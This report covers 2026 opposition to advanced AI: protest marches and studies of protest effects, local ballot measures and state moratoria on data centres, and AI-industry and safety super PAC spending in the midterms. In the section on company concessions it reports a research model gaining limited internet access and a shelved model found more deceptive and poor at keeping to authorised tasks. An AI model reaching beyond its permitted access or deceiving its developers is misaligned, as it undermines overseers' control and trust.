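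On 5 December, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds more people from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Pull the Plug's invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, listed misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and environmental damage, and called for regulation and democratic oversight. The groups that had partnered in February had now held separate marches two weeks apart. The same day, several hundred people gathered in Stockholm to demand a pause in developing the most advanced systems, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026).

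### What researchers have measured

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because people protest most where opinion is already moving their way. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and colleagues (2013) addressed this problem by using rainfall on 15 April 2009, when the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the country. They compared counties where rain kept people at home with counties that had been just as likely to get rain but stayed dry. Since rain on one particular day has nothing to do with local politics, any later difference between the two groups probably came from the size of the rallies.

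Counties with dry weather on the day of the Tea Party rallies later had stronger Tea Party organisations and gave Republicans more votes in the 2010 congressional elections. Representatives from areas with larger rallies also voted more conservatively. Each additional protester produced well over one additional Republican vote, so the rallies must have influenced people who did not attend. The most likely explanation is that some protesters went home and organised.

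That is encouraging for PauseAI, whose marches double as recruiting events. But the Tea Party had friendly coverage on national television and a major party ready to receive its votes. Americans who leave an AI march determined to vote on the issue have no obvious party to choose.

*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) compared counties near Black-led protests in the 1960s with similar counties further away. Nonviolent protest nearby raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Violence by protesters had the opposite effect. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed the murder of Martin Luther King, to estimate that violence moved 1.5 to 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's election.

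In Wasow's data, peaceful protests drew the most sympathetic coverage when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers. AI campaigners have been peaceful, and the authorities have mostly left them alone. London's police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon on 5 December. Newspapers are less interested in marches that meet no violence, which helps to explain the appeal of hunger strikes, in which protesters suffer without being attacked.

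The radical flank effect is the change in support for a movement's moderate groups caused by the actions of its radical ones. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, tested it in two experiments with 2,772 people, using invented animal-rights and climate groups. Support for a moderate group rose when participants also read about a group that used extreme tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. A group with an extreme goal but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

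*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group. The survey had no comparison group of people who had not heard about the protest, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment.

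Radical tactics tend to hurt the group that uses them. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found that people identified less with protesters who blocked roads or damaged property. By this account, StopAI's blockades would make StopAI less popular and PauseAI more popular, provided the public can tell the two apart, which is doubtful because their names are so similar. Confusing them would do more harm if anyone turned to violence. In November 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat that it linked to a person once associated with StopAI. StopAI restated its commitment to nonviolence.

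### The 3.5 per cent rule

Activists often cite a rule that no government withstands a nonviolent campaign once 3.5 per cent of the population takes part. It comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's work on campaigns since 1900. The United States has about 343 million people and the United Kingdom about 69 million, so the rule would require 12 million Americans or 2.4 million Britons. The highest estimate for the November march in London is 1,000. If attendance kept doubling every seven months, which is unlikely, British marches would reach 2.4 million in the middle of 2033.

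The rule is based on campaigns to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence. A dictator depends on soldiers who will shoot and clerks who will turn up for work, and a crowd of millions usually includes their relatives. When enough soldiers and clerks stop obeying, the regime falls. An AI company depends on researchers, chips, electricity and investors rather than on the public's obedience, so a few hundred resigning engineers might do it more damage than a million marchers. British marchers are also a long way from the American companies and officials who make most of the decisions.

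Even for campaigns against regimes, the figure describes past cases and does not guarantee success. Very few campaigns have reached 3.5 per cent, and those that did were already popular, so it is hard to separate the effect of turnout from that of public support. In a 2020 update, Chenoweth named two campaigns that had passed the threshold and failed, in Brunei and Bahrain, and stressed that most successful campaigns had never reached it. Governments have also learned to resist. *We Need People Power to Address a World in Peril* (Merriman, 2023) reports that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns of this kind fell from 65 per cent in the 1990s to 34 per cent in the 2010s.

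A movement that wants a policy may need far fewer people than one that wants a revolution. The nuclear freeze rally of 1982 drew about 0.4 per cent of Americans and worried the White House. Merriman also cites a study of American states between 1990 and 2007 in which emissions fell where environmental protest increased. This is closer to the case of AI because the target was an industry. However, states that were turning greener anyway might have had both more protest and less pollution.

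But much larger crowds have failed to change a policy. On 15 February 2003, between 750,000 and two million people marched in London against invading Iraq, and British troops joined the invasion less than five weeks later. That precedent casts doubt on one of PauseAI UK's two scenarios for success, in which an AI disaster brings a million people to Westminster and the prime minister "is obliged to respond" by opening talks on a pause.

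A commenter on PauseAI UK's review put the odds of that scenario at 0.5 per cent, multiplying a 50 per cent chance that protests kept doubling by a 10 per cent chance of a suitable disaster and a 10 per cent chance that a government responded. The chapter replied that the last two were connected, since a frightened government would be much more likely to act, and it raised the chance of a disaster to 30 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance of a government response, the result would be 7.5 per cent. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but both sides agreed that the plan depends on a disaster happening first.

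### Marching or quiet policy work

Many people who think advanced AI is dangerous reject marches and prefer to place technical experts in ministries and legislators' offices, test models and draft standards. They argue that officials need text they can put into a bill, and that officials stop inviting people who denounce them in the street. Some also think a pause is the wrong demand. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would deprive safety researchers of the models they need to study, push development towards less careful countries and let hardware accumulate that could enable a sudden leap in AI capabilities when the pause ended.

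Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has lost patience with this camp. Much of it belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she predicts that effective altruists will split into supporters and opponents of the AI industry, and argues that technical safety work will become meaningful only after a pause backed by real regulatory power. If she is right, experts who stay quiet are helping companies look responsible while the dangerous work continues.

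PauseAI UK's record suggests that the two approaches can be combined. It organised an open letter to Google DeepMind that 63 British politicians signed, proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety and helped write some of the speeches. Three MPs used its notes, and one of them, Iqbal Mohamed, tabled an amendment the group had drafted to a cybersecurity bill. When the same commenter pressed it, the chapter also admitted that its film screening in Parliament attracted two MPs and one member of the House of Lords. This is ordinary lobbying on a small scale, and marches may help it by showing MPs that the group has supporters.

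The sharpest dispute has been over civility. In 2026 the international PauseAI organisation withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leaders, explaining that its volunteers condemn harmful actions but do not attack anyone's character. *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a post that reproduced the organisation's email, drew a long and bad-tempered discussion. According to one participant, Elmore's case for confrontation is that the situation is an emergency, that people ignore polite criticism, that anger can be the first step towards a change of mind, and that naming individuals brings in donors and recruits. Several others thought it absurd to treat criticism of character as a breach of nonviolence. One person had hesitated to join PauseAI in Britain because the two organisations seemed to be the same.

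Another participant pointed out that safety researchers inside the companies can produce evidence for campaigners to show politicians, but have little reason to help a movement that wants to put them on trial. Coxon's resignation strengthens this argument, since an insider did more for recruitment in a week than the campaigns had in three years. Elmore's supporters could answer that Coxon quit, just as Elmore had been telling AI researchers to do.

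### Who pays for the movement

Critics of the movement say a handful of rich people have manufactured it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has traced hundreds of millions of dollars from a few donors with ties to effective altruism to organisations that warn of extinction. In 2025 OpenAI pursued a similar suspicion in its court fight with Elon Musk. NBC News reported that the company had subpoenaed at least seven non-profit critics, partly to find out whether Musk was funding them.

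The charge is partly true of the wider field, where a few very large donors pay for much of the research and lobbying. It fits the street groups badly, because donors who wanted to manufacture a protest movement would presumably have paid for it, and these groups are short of money. PauseAI UK's £100,000 a year would cover two or three modest salaries, and in early 2026 the group had no money secured beyond the end of June. PauseAI US (2024) appealed for donations after getting nothing in the main grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the wealth of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. A participant in the argument over PauseAI US claimed that the fund had refused to support advocacy at all.

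Newer groups may be better funded. Humans in Control, a partner in the October walkout, is openly seeking large and small donations (HIC, 2026). Money can also enlarge a crowd. PauseAI UK said that attendance always tracked the work put into organising, and that its February 2025 protest was small because Miller had been busy. A big march is therefore evidence of good organisation as much as of public feeling. The polls are a better reply to the critics, since donors did not pay the majority of Americans who told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast.

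### Whether the companies yielded

The best evidence that campaigners won a concession is modest. In an August 2025 letter, PauseAI UK accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments because it had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. This change matched the campaigners' specific demand, though Google may have been planning it anyway.

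Hassabis has also said he would support a pause in principle, which is close to what Trazzi had demanded in his fast. PauseAI's marchers asked the other chief executives to say the same. But support in principle doesn't commit a company to anything while its rivals keep developing AI.

OpenAI went further in 2026 and stopped some work. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says it did so because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. When training resumed, the company cut off live internet access and set up a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

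On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* had found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

Protesters don't appear in any of these explanations. That is weak evidence, since few companies would admit to giving in to protesters, but the dates also suggest that protest did not cause these decisions. The August pause came three weeks before Coxon resigned, when Irreplaceable had only just launched. The September pause began five days after the protest at Downing Street, but it also followed a specific breach that would have worried the company's engineers even without protests. OpenAI had shelved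 its model three weeks before anyone walked out.

Public attention may still have affected how OpenAI responded. After Coxon's posts, a second escape would have been a much bigger scandal, so OpenAI had more reason to stop for eleven days than to patch the fault and carry on. The August pause suggests OpenAI might have stopped anyway. In November, the busiest month of marches so far, it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

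## Local votes against data centres

By December 2026 people fighting data centres could point to hundreds of local rules, while the marchers had a few modest concessions from AI companies. Lansing (2026), in *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?*, cites a tracker that counted 28 local measures by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later. Lansing's newsletter sides with the campaigners, and the tracker counts mild regulations together with outright bans. Stricter counts are lower but still large. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reported that at least 100 localities had approved pauses by July. By August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to Aton (2026) in *Coming to a county near you*.

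Land-use law accounts for much of the difference. American states mostly leave zoning, the rules on what may stand on a piece of land, to cities, townships and counties. A developer who wants to build on farmland therefore needs the consent of officials who live nearby and whose neighbours can vote them out. Residents can also see what is proposed and object to it without having a view on superintelligence. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* describes a data centre proposed for Massena, in northern New York, with 316 diesel generators and three buildings, the smallest about twice the size of the nearest Walmart. A majority on one local board can stop such a project at that site. If the board approves it, residents in many places can overturn the decision in a referendum, whereas Americans cannot overturn an act of Congress that way.

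### From a proposed site to a ban

A developer usually starts by finding land and asking the council to rezone it. In Wilmington, Ohio, a proposed $6 billion data centre needed four parcels of rural residential land, and the city agreed to rezone them as light industrial. Residents who hear about a project early enough can turn up and object. When a developer wanted to build a 300-megawatt data centre in Lysander, near Syracuse in New York, more than 350 residents came to a town board meeting in May 2026 to object. The board unanimously approved a six-month moratorium.

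If the council has already approved a rezoning, residents can petition for a referendum on it. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* lists the number of signatures that several campaigns needed. Opponents in Wilmington needed 1,122, equal to 35 per cent of the votes cast there in the last election for governor, and filed 1,529. In Frederick County, Maryland, where the council had rezoned 838 acres, opponents needed 15,611 and officials accepted 21,029.

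Many petitions fail before anyone votes. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the properties. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on tax breaks for a data centre. Campaigners in Joplin, Missouri, collected little more than half the signatures they needed. When the council in Mason, Michigan, faced a referendum on data centre rules that campaigners thought too weak, it repealed the rules, and the mayor pointed out that the council could pass them again at the next meeting.

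A referendum on rezoning can block one project. Campaigners who also want to block the next one can use an initiative, in which citizens write the rule themselves. The rule may ban all data centres, ban those above a certain size, or require a public vote on each large project. Some campaigns target public subsidies. In April 2026, 66 per cent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed an initiative that gives residents a say over large tax-financing districts, which cities use to subsidise development. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) calls it the first ballot measure of its kind.

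The most durable rules are those that a later council cannot repeal, such as the data centre ban that voters in Monterey Park, California, approved before the November elections. Amy Wong, a local campaigner, told Governing that the ban would hold "even if data center developers wanted to spend money" on friendly candidates. The developer had withdrawn in March and stayed out of the campaign, so the ban had no organised opponent. A company that can look for land elsewhere may have little reason to spend money winning over one suburb.

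Local governments' power to block data centres depends on state law. The Texas Tribune reports that Hill County approved the first data centre moratorium in Texas in May 2026 and rescinded it a month later, after a developer sued for $100 million. Officials in Hood County had already rejected two proposed moratoria because a state senator warned that they had no authority to impose one. The city of San Marcos passed a moratorium in June.

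### The votes of 3 November 2026

By 11 August 2026, American voters had decided four local measures on data centres, and Ballotpedia (2026) found that they had favoured limits in all four. On 3 November they decided 41 more in 10 states, including 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. They chose the more restrictive side in all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centres.

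The total of 40 combines several kinds of decision. The table uses Ballotpedia's breakdown, which Williams (2026) reports in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*.

| Result | Number | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban approved | 5 | Binding |
| Partial ban approved, such as a size cap | 12 | Binding |
| Six-month moratorium approved, all in Maine | 3 | Binding but temporary |
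| Other restriction or statement of opposition approved | 7 | Some binding, some advisory |
| Proposal to allow or support data centres defeated | 13 | Some binding, some advisory |
| Extra review rejected, in Harwood | 1 | No new restriction |

At least 20 of the 41 measures therefore created a binding ban or moratorium. Several of the others also have legal force. Wilmington's voters overturned all four rezonings. Grove City, Ohio, will require a public vote on certain large developments, including any that use more than 50 acres, at least 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, adopted a similar rule for projects costing over $450 million on the site of a former General Motors plant, where a developer had proposed an $8 billion, 800-megawatt data centre, according to Ballotpedia.

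The advisory votes were mostly in Illinois, where residents of Joliet and three townships told their officials not to permit new data centres. One community in New Jersey did much the same. Officials can legally ignore these votes, but they may be reluctant to because of what happened in Piqua, Ohio. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, reports that voters in this city of 20,000 removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed Meta's planned data centre of up to 1.4 gigawatts.

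Four Ohio cities (Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury) banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists five more places in Ohio, including Piqua, that approved outright bans, while Ballotpedia counted only three. The counts probably differ because one source classifies bans on large sites as outright bans and the other does not.

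Few of these contests were close. Alhambra, California, passed its ban with about 82 per cent of the vote, and Edgewater, Florida, with about 77 per cent. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots group, helped ten cities and villages amend their charters, which work as local constitutions. All ten amendments passed, several with more than 70 per cent.

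Campaigners had wanted to put a 25-megawatt cap into Ohio's state constitution. They needed 413,487 valid signatures by 1 July, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026). That was nearly 370 times as many as the campaign in Wilmington needed. The measures Ohioans voted on in November were local.

These results are some of the best evidence for the weak reading of Suleyman's claim, that public pressure makes restraint more likely. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that citizens, rather than officials, initiated more than half of the measures. Wilmington comes close to a controlled comparison because its officials and voters both decided on rezoning the same land. The officials approved the rezoning, and the voters reversed it. Without the petition, the approval would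 have stood. But campaigners chose where to hold many of these votes, presumably in places where they expected to win, so the 40-to-1 record does not mean that 40 out of 41 American towns would vote the same way.

### State moratoria

State legislatures have been much more hesitant. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills in the 2025–26 session (cited in North Dakota Legislature, 2026). Hardly any of these bills reached a governor's desk, and the statewide pauses that took effect came from governors acting alone.

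| State | Measure | Size affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Moratorium until November 2027 | Over 20 MW | Passed, then vetoed in April 2026 |
| New York | Governor's pause on state environmental permits | 50 MW and above | In force since 14 July 2026 |
| New York | One-year moratorium bill | Over 20 MW | Passed in June 2026, unsigned on 2 December |
| Texas | Governor's halt to grid approvals, later to state permits | Unclear | Ordered in August and September 2026 |
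| Oregon | Governor's request to pause environmental permits | Not stated | A moratorium in practice |
| New Hampshire | One-year moratorium bill | Any | Failed |
| Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont, Wisconsin | Moratorium bills of various lengths | 100 MW and above | Introduced, not passed by June 2026 |

Maine came closest to enacting a law. Governor Janet Mills said she supported a temporary moratorium but vetoed the bill because it had no exemption for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. She was concerned about the jobs tied to that project, according to Reuters' *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026).

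New York's pause is narrower than the word "moratorium" suggests. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul's order covers only discretionary environmental permits from one state agency, and runs until officials finish a study of the industry's effects. Her office expects the study to take up to a year, but Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes that the order sets no such limit. Hochul or a successor could also withdraw the order without the vote needed to repeal a statute. Legislators passed a broader bill in June, but Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026) reports that it had not yet reached Hochul on 2 December.

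New York also lost little from the pause at first. Izaguirre (2026), in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*, describes the state as having almost none, though Quartz (2026) counts more than 130, so most must be small. The state could lose more later, since projects needing more than 12 gigawatts, including data centres, were waiting to join its grid.

Texas had much more to lose, because it is the country's second-largest data-centre market after Virginia. In August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, told regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centres until they had audited the projects in the queue. The order left out El Paso and other areas beyond the main Texas grid, as well as data centres that generate their own power. The state's agriculture commissioner, also a Republican, called the order "all hat and no cattle". On 21 September Abbott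 also told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits. In November he lost to a Democrat who wanted a full moratorium.

Some states have instead given local governments more power or set conditions on building. South Dakota dropped a statewide moratorium and passed a law that lets local governments ban data centres, according to Commercial Property Executive's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* Pennsylvania enacted what its governor called the "strictest guardrails in the nation" (quoted in McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, 2026). In Virginia, which has the most data centres of any state, a proposal for a three-year pause was only weeks old when the November elections were held.

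### What residents object to

National opinion on data centres is about as lopsided as the local results. An NBC News exit poll in November found that 76 per cent of voters would oppose a new data centre in their community, and 77 per cent of voters across the local measures took the restrictive side. In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction. The Ohio result is the most informative of the three, because a person can object to a data centre next door but accept one in another town, whereas a statewide ban would apply to everyone.

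Much of the opposition is about household bills and local surroundings. According to Brookings, recent polls found that the most common worries were environmental damage, costs and large technology companies moving nearby. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door. Residents of Monterey Park complained of noise, air pollution and electricity rates. Residents of Tonawanda, New York, also mentioned property values and the site's toxic history. In rural Texas the complaint was partly about fairness. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that people had watched the state give billions to data centres while saying it had no money for schools.

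Some fears about electricity bills rest on shaky figures. Quartz reports that bills near major data centre hubs rose by as much as 267 per cent in five years. That number appears to come from a Bloomberg analysis of wholesale prices, which make up only part of a household's bill. Bills have still risen in many places, and residents don't need to know the exact cause to be angry about the increase.

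Some opponents also worry about AI itself, but this is harder to measure. Brookings mentions people who fear that AI will take jobs or that technology companies are gaining too much power, and describes data centres as the physical form of an industry they distrust. No well-known survey measures how opponents rank these motives against noise or water, but the text of the measures is a clue. Grove City's rule is written in terms of acres, megawatts and gallons, and Perry, another Ohio community, wants financial guarantees from developers who seek tax breaks. Neither rule depends on what the computers would be used for, so a site that trained frontier models would face the same requirements as one that stored photographs.

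### Jobs and tax revenue

The industry mainly argues that a town turns away money when it refuses a data centre. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Commercial Property Executive that states with moratoria may lose long-term investment, well-paid jobs and tax revenue. His colleague Khara Boender said that Monterey Park's ban "sends a signal that the area is closed for business".

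The case for data centres is stronger on tax than on jobs. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, gets more than a third of its general revenue from them, and that money pays for schools and roads. Data centres create few permanent jobs for their size. The developer of a proposed 200-megawatt site in Ilion, New York, promised about 274 permanent jobs and more than 1,000 in construction, but those totals also covered housing and shops. States also exempt data centres from some taxes. Ruddock cites an estimate by the research group Good Jobs First that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost the state close to $3.3 billion.

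Ohio already had more than 200 data centres in operation, so its voters had some experience with them. They still voted for restrictions, perhaps because the noise of a data centre's cooling fans is easier to notice than the tax revenue it brings.

### Whether the refusals slow frontier AI

A 25-megawatt cap would exclude any modern frontier training site. Stargate Frontier, under construction in Shackelford County, Texas, is planned at 1,820 megawatts, or 73 times the cap. Nexus Hubbard, another Texas site, intended mostly for Anthropic, would reach 6,400 megawatts, or 256 times the cap. A town with the cap could still host a site large enough to train Meta's largest model of 2024, which used about 16,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip that year. Each H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, so 25 megawatts could run about 18,000 of them.

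But a cap in Defiance or Sunbury applies only there. Some of the Ohio measures were preventive, and banning a data centre that nobody has proposed doesn't reduce computing capacity. Where a real project is at stake, the developer may move it to another county or state. JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026) reports that critics of Maine's bill made this argument. The risk of losing jobs to a state like New Hampshire is a good reason for Maine to hesitate. But the argument also undercuts the industry's warnings about national AI capacity, because the country loses very little computing when a project moves from one state to another.

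McGuireWoods cites an estimate that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects. At the $10 million per megawatt proposed in Janesville, that would be about 6.4 gigawatts, the planned size of Nexus Hubbard alone. The estimate seems to date from 2025, before most of the bans, so the total is probably higher now. It also doesn't separate cancelled projects from those that were delayed or moved elsewhere. The Texas queue presents the same difficulty. It held more than 1,800 projects totalling 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record peak demand, and most of them will never be built, whatever voters decide.

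Developers find it harder to relocate projects as more places refuse them. Brookings argued in July that moratoria would not slow projects already under way, which is probably still right. But that was before Texas, where many developers went when other states refused them, stopped issuing permits. After the November elections, Goldman Sachs estimated that the states likely to restrict data centres held about 45 per cent of planned American capacity. That is an upper limit on the direct loss, since few of those states will refuse every project and some projects will move.

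Delay can damage a project even if it survives. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that banks had become more selective about which data centres they would finance, and that the Texas governor's office had stopped answering developers' emails. In West Germany, delays and new safety rules more than doubled the estimated cost of nuclear electricity. AI companies are richer than the German utilities were, and can avoid a stalled queue for grid connections by generating power on site. But on-site power also meets opposition. In Memphis, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over gas turbines at a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI.

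Companies can also build abroad. Newsroom America relays a report in the *South China Morning Post* that the American votes could help China's ambitions in AI. American companies are more likely to build in a friendly country with cheap energy than in China. OpenAI and its partners, for example, announced a very large site in the United Arab Emirates in 2025. For people who fear superintelligence, a site abroad could be worse than one in Ohio, because American inspectors would find it harder to see what went on inside.

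Some campaigners see data centres as the best available way to slow AI. Chips need buildings and power, and a half-built data centre is much easier to find and stop than a training method. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026), written for companies that follow state policy, warns that successful measures could substantially affect AI capacity. Bernie Sanders has argued since late 2025 that a moratorium would give democracy time to catch up with the technology. The bill he introduced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would pause AI data centres above 20 megawatts across the country until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. Companies that now lobby against such legislation would then need it to pass before they could build data centres of that size. The bill has made little progress, partly because members of both parties fear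 falling behind China.

This strategy relies on allies whose complaints can be resolved without restricting AI. In June 2026 Abbott told Texas regulators to make data centres pay the full cost of the electrical equipment they need, and a bill to protect ratepayers has advanced in the House of Representatives. A company that covers its neighbours' bills, recycles its water and muffles its fans would address most of the objections residents raised at the meetings in Lysander and Tonawanda, without accepting any limits on the models it trains.

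## Elections and campaign money

Voters in Wilmington could overturn a rezoning themselves, but people who want a federal law on AI need Congress to pass it, and members of Congress listen most closely when they fear losing their seats.

A small number of voters can make a representative fear losing. If 2 per cent of voters switch from the representative to the challenger over AI, the representative's lead shrinks by 4 percentage points, enough to decide a close race. A representative who leads by 30 points can ignore those voters, unless a rival from the same party takes up the issue in the primary, the earlier vote in which a party picks its candidate. In either race, somebody has to tell voters how the candidates differ on AI, and advertising is expensive.

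Much of the campaign money comes from super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. A super PAC that opposes regulation can cancel an electoral threat by attacking legislators who write strict bills, or by buying a friendly member enough advertising to make up for the votes that member loses by siding with it. One that supports regulation can strengthen the threat by rewarding the legislators who write those bills and attacking their opponents. Much of the effect may be on politicians who are not in the race. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, as saying that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians".

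The cryptocurrency industry had already tried this strategy. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, and that a major bill the industry wanted later became law. Fairshake supported allies in both parties and opposed candidates who favoured tougher rules. But few voters had strong feelings about cryptocurrency, whereas most already distrusted AI when the AI industry's super PACs appeared.

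### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. By April 2026, it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The largest donors, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026), were the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million. The Brockmans gave their own money, so headlines that call this OpenAI's network slightly overstate the company's role.

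The network wants light regulation and a single federal framework that preempts state laws. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), its declared aim is to fight policies that would hold back innovation, slow the spread of AI's benefits or let China achieve "global AI superiority".

Public First started a few months later as a direct counterweight. Its central organisation, Public First Action, is a non-profit led by Brad Carson that campaigns for stronger safeguards and has fought preemption attempts. Anthropic has given it $40 million, and Amodei gave $1 million to the network's super PACs.

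The two networks are closer on policy than their quarrel suggests. CNBC found that both support some safeguards and want to protect children online. Leading the Future came to support New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, after the governor weakened it. Carson called preemption "a natural part of our constitutional order," provided Congress first passes a comprehensive law. They disagree mainly about how much protection Congress should require before it overrides state laws.

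Each network also has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, which lets it win allies in both parties and tell each party's voters what they like to hear. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while its Republican arm promoted Chris Gober in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". The Gober advertisement cost about $372,000 to air and never explicitly mentioned AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Chenoweth (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that most of the AI super PACs' advertisements did not mention AI.

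A voter won over by an advertisement that doesn't mention AI has expressed no opinion about AI, so the candidate's victory is poor evidence of what the public wants. Such advertisements also do nothing to make AI a more important issue to voters. Leaving AI out does make sense for a network that wants a grateful member of Congress more than a public argument about AI.

### Why the spending totals differ

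Reports of what AI groups spent in 2026 range from about $50 million to more than $110 million, mostly because they count different things. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries alone. Gage's figure of $72.3 million covers spending for or against federal candidates that AI-focused super PACs had reported by 6 November. The widely quoted $79 million comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, and covers AI super PACs' spending across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle.

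Bloomberg put the total at $110 million. A figure that high must include money the trackers leave out, most likely spending on state races and by non-profits. Leading the Future, for example, helped fund a group supporting a candidate for governor of Florida. White's tracker shows a similar figure, $112 million, in *Election results*, but the two are not comparable because White's combines crypto and AI super PACs and covers only general elections.

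These sums are small for an American election. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) counts $3.69 billion of outside spending on 474 Senate and House races, so $79 million is about 2 per cent of that total. The money could matter only in races where the networks concentrated it.

According to Gage's breakdown, groups that wanted tighter rules outspent the industry's side, $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

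### The New York primary

The networks spent the most money in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where Democrats held a primary on 23 June 2026 to replace the retiring congressman Jerry Nadler. One candidate, Alex Bores, had written the RAISE Act as a member of the state assembly. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him.

Bores lost even though his supporters spent more than one and a half times as much as the side attacking him, by any of the available counts. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, which leaves about $13 million for Public First. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives Public First's share as about $15 million, and Rogelberg counts $19 million from all the super PACs that favoured safety rules. The highest figure probably includes allied groups, such as one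 funded by staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly, who won with 39 per cent. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, who was not part of the fight over AI, had put $10 million behind him. The $8.1 million therefore seems to have been one of several handicaps for Bores.

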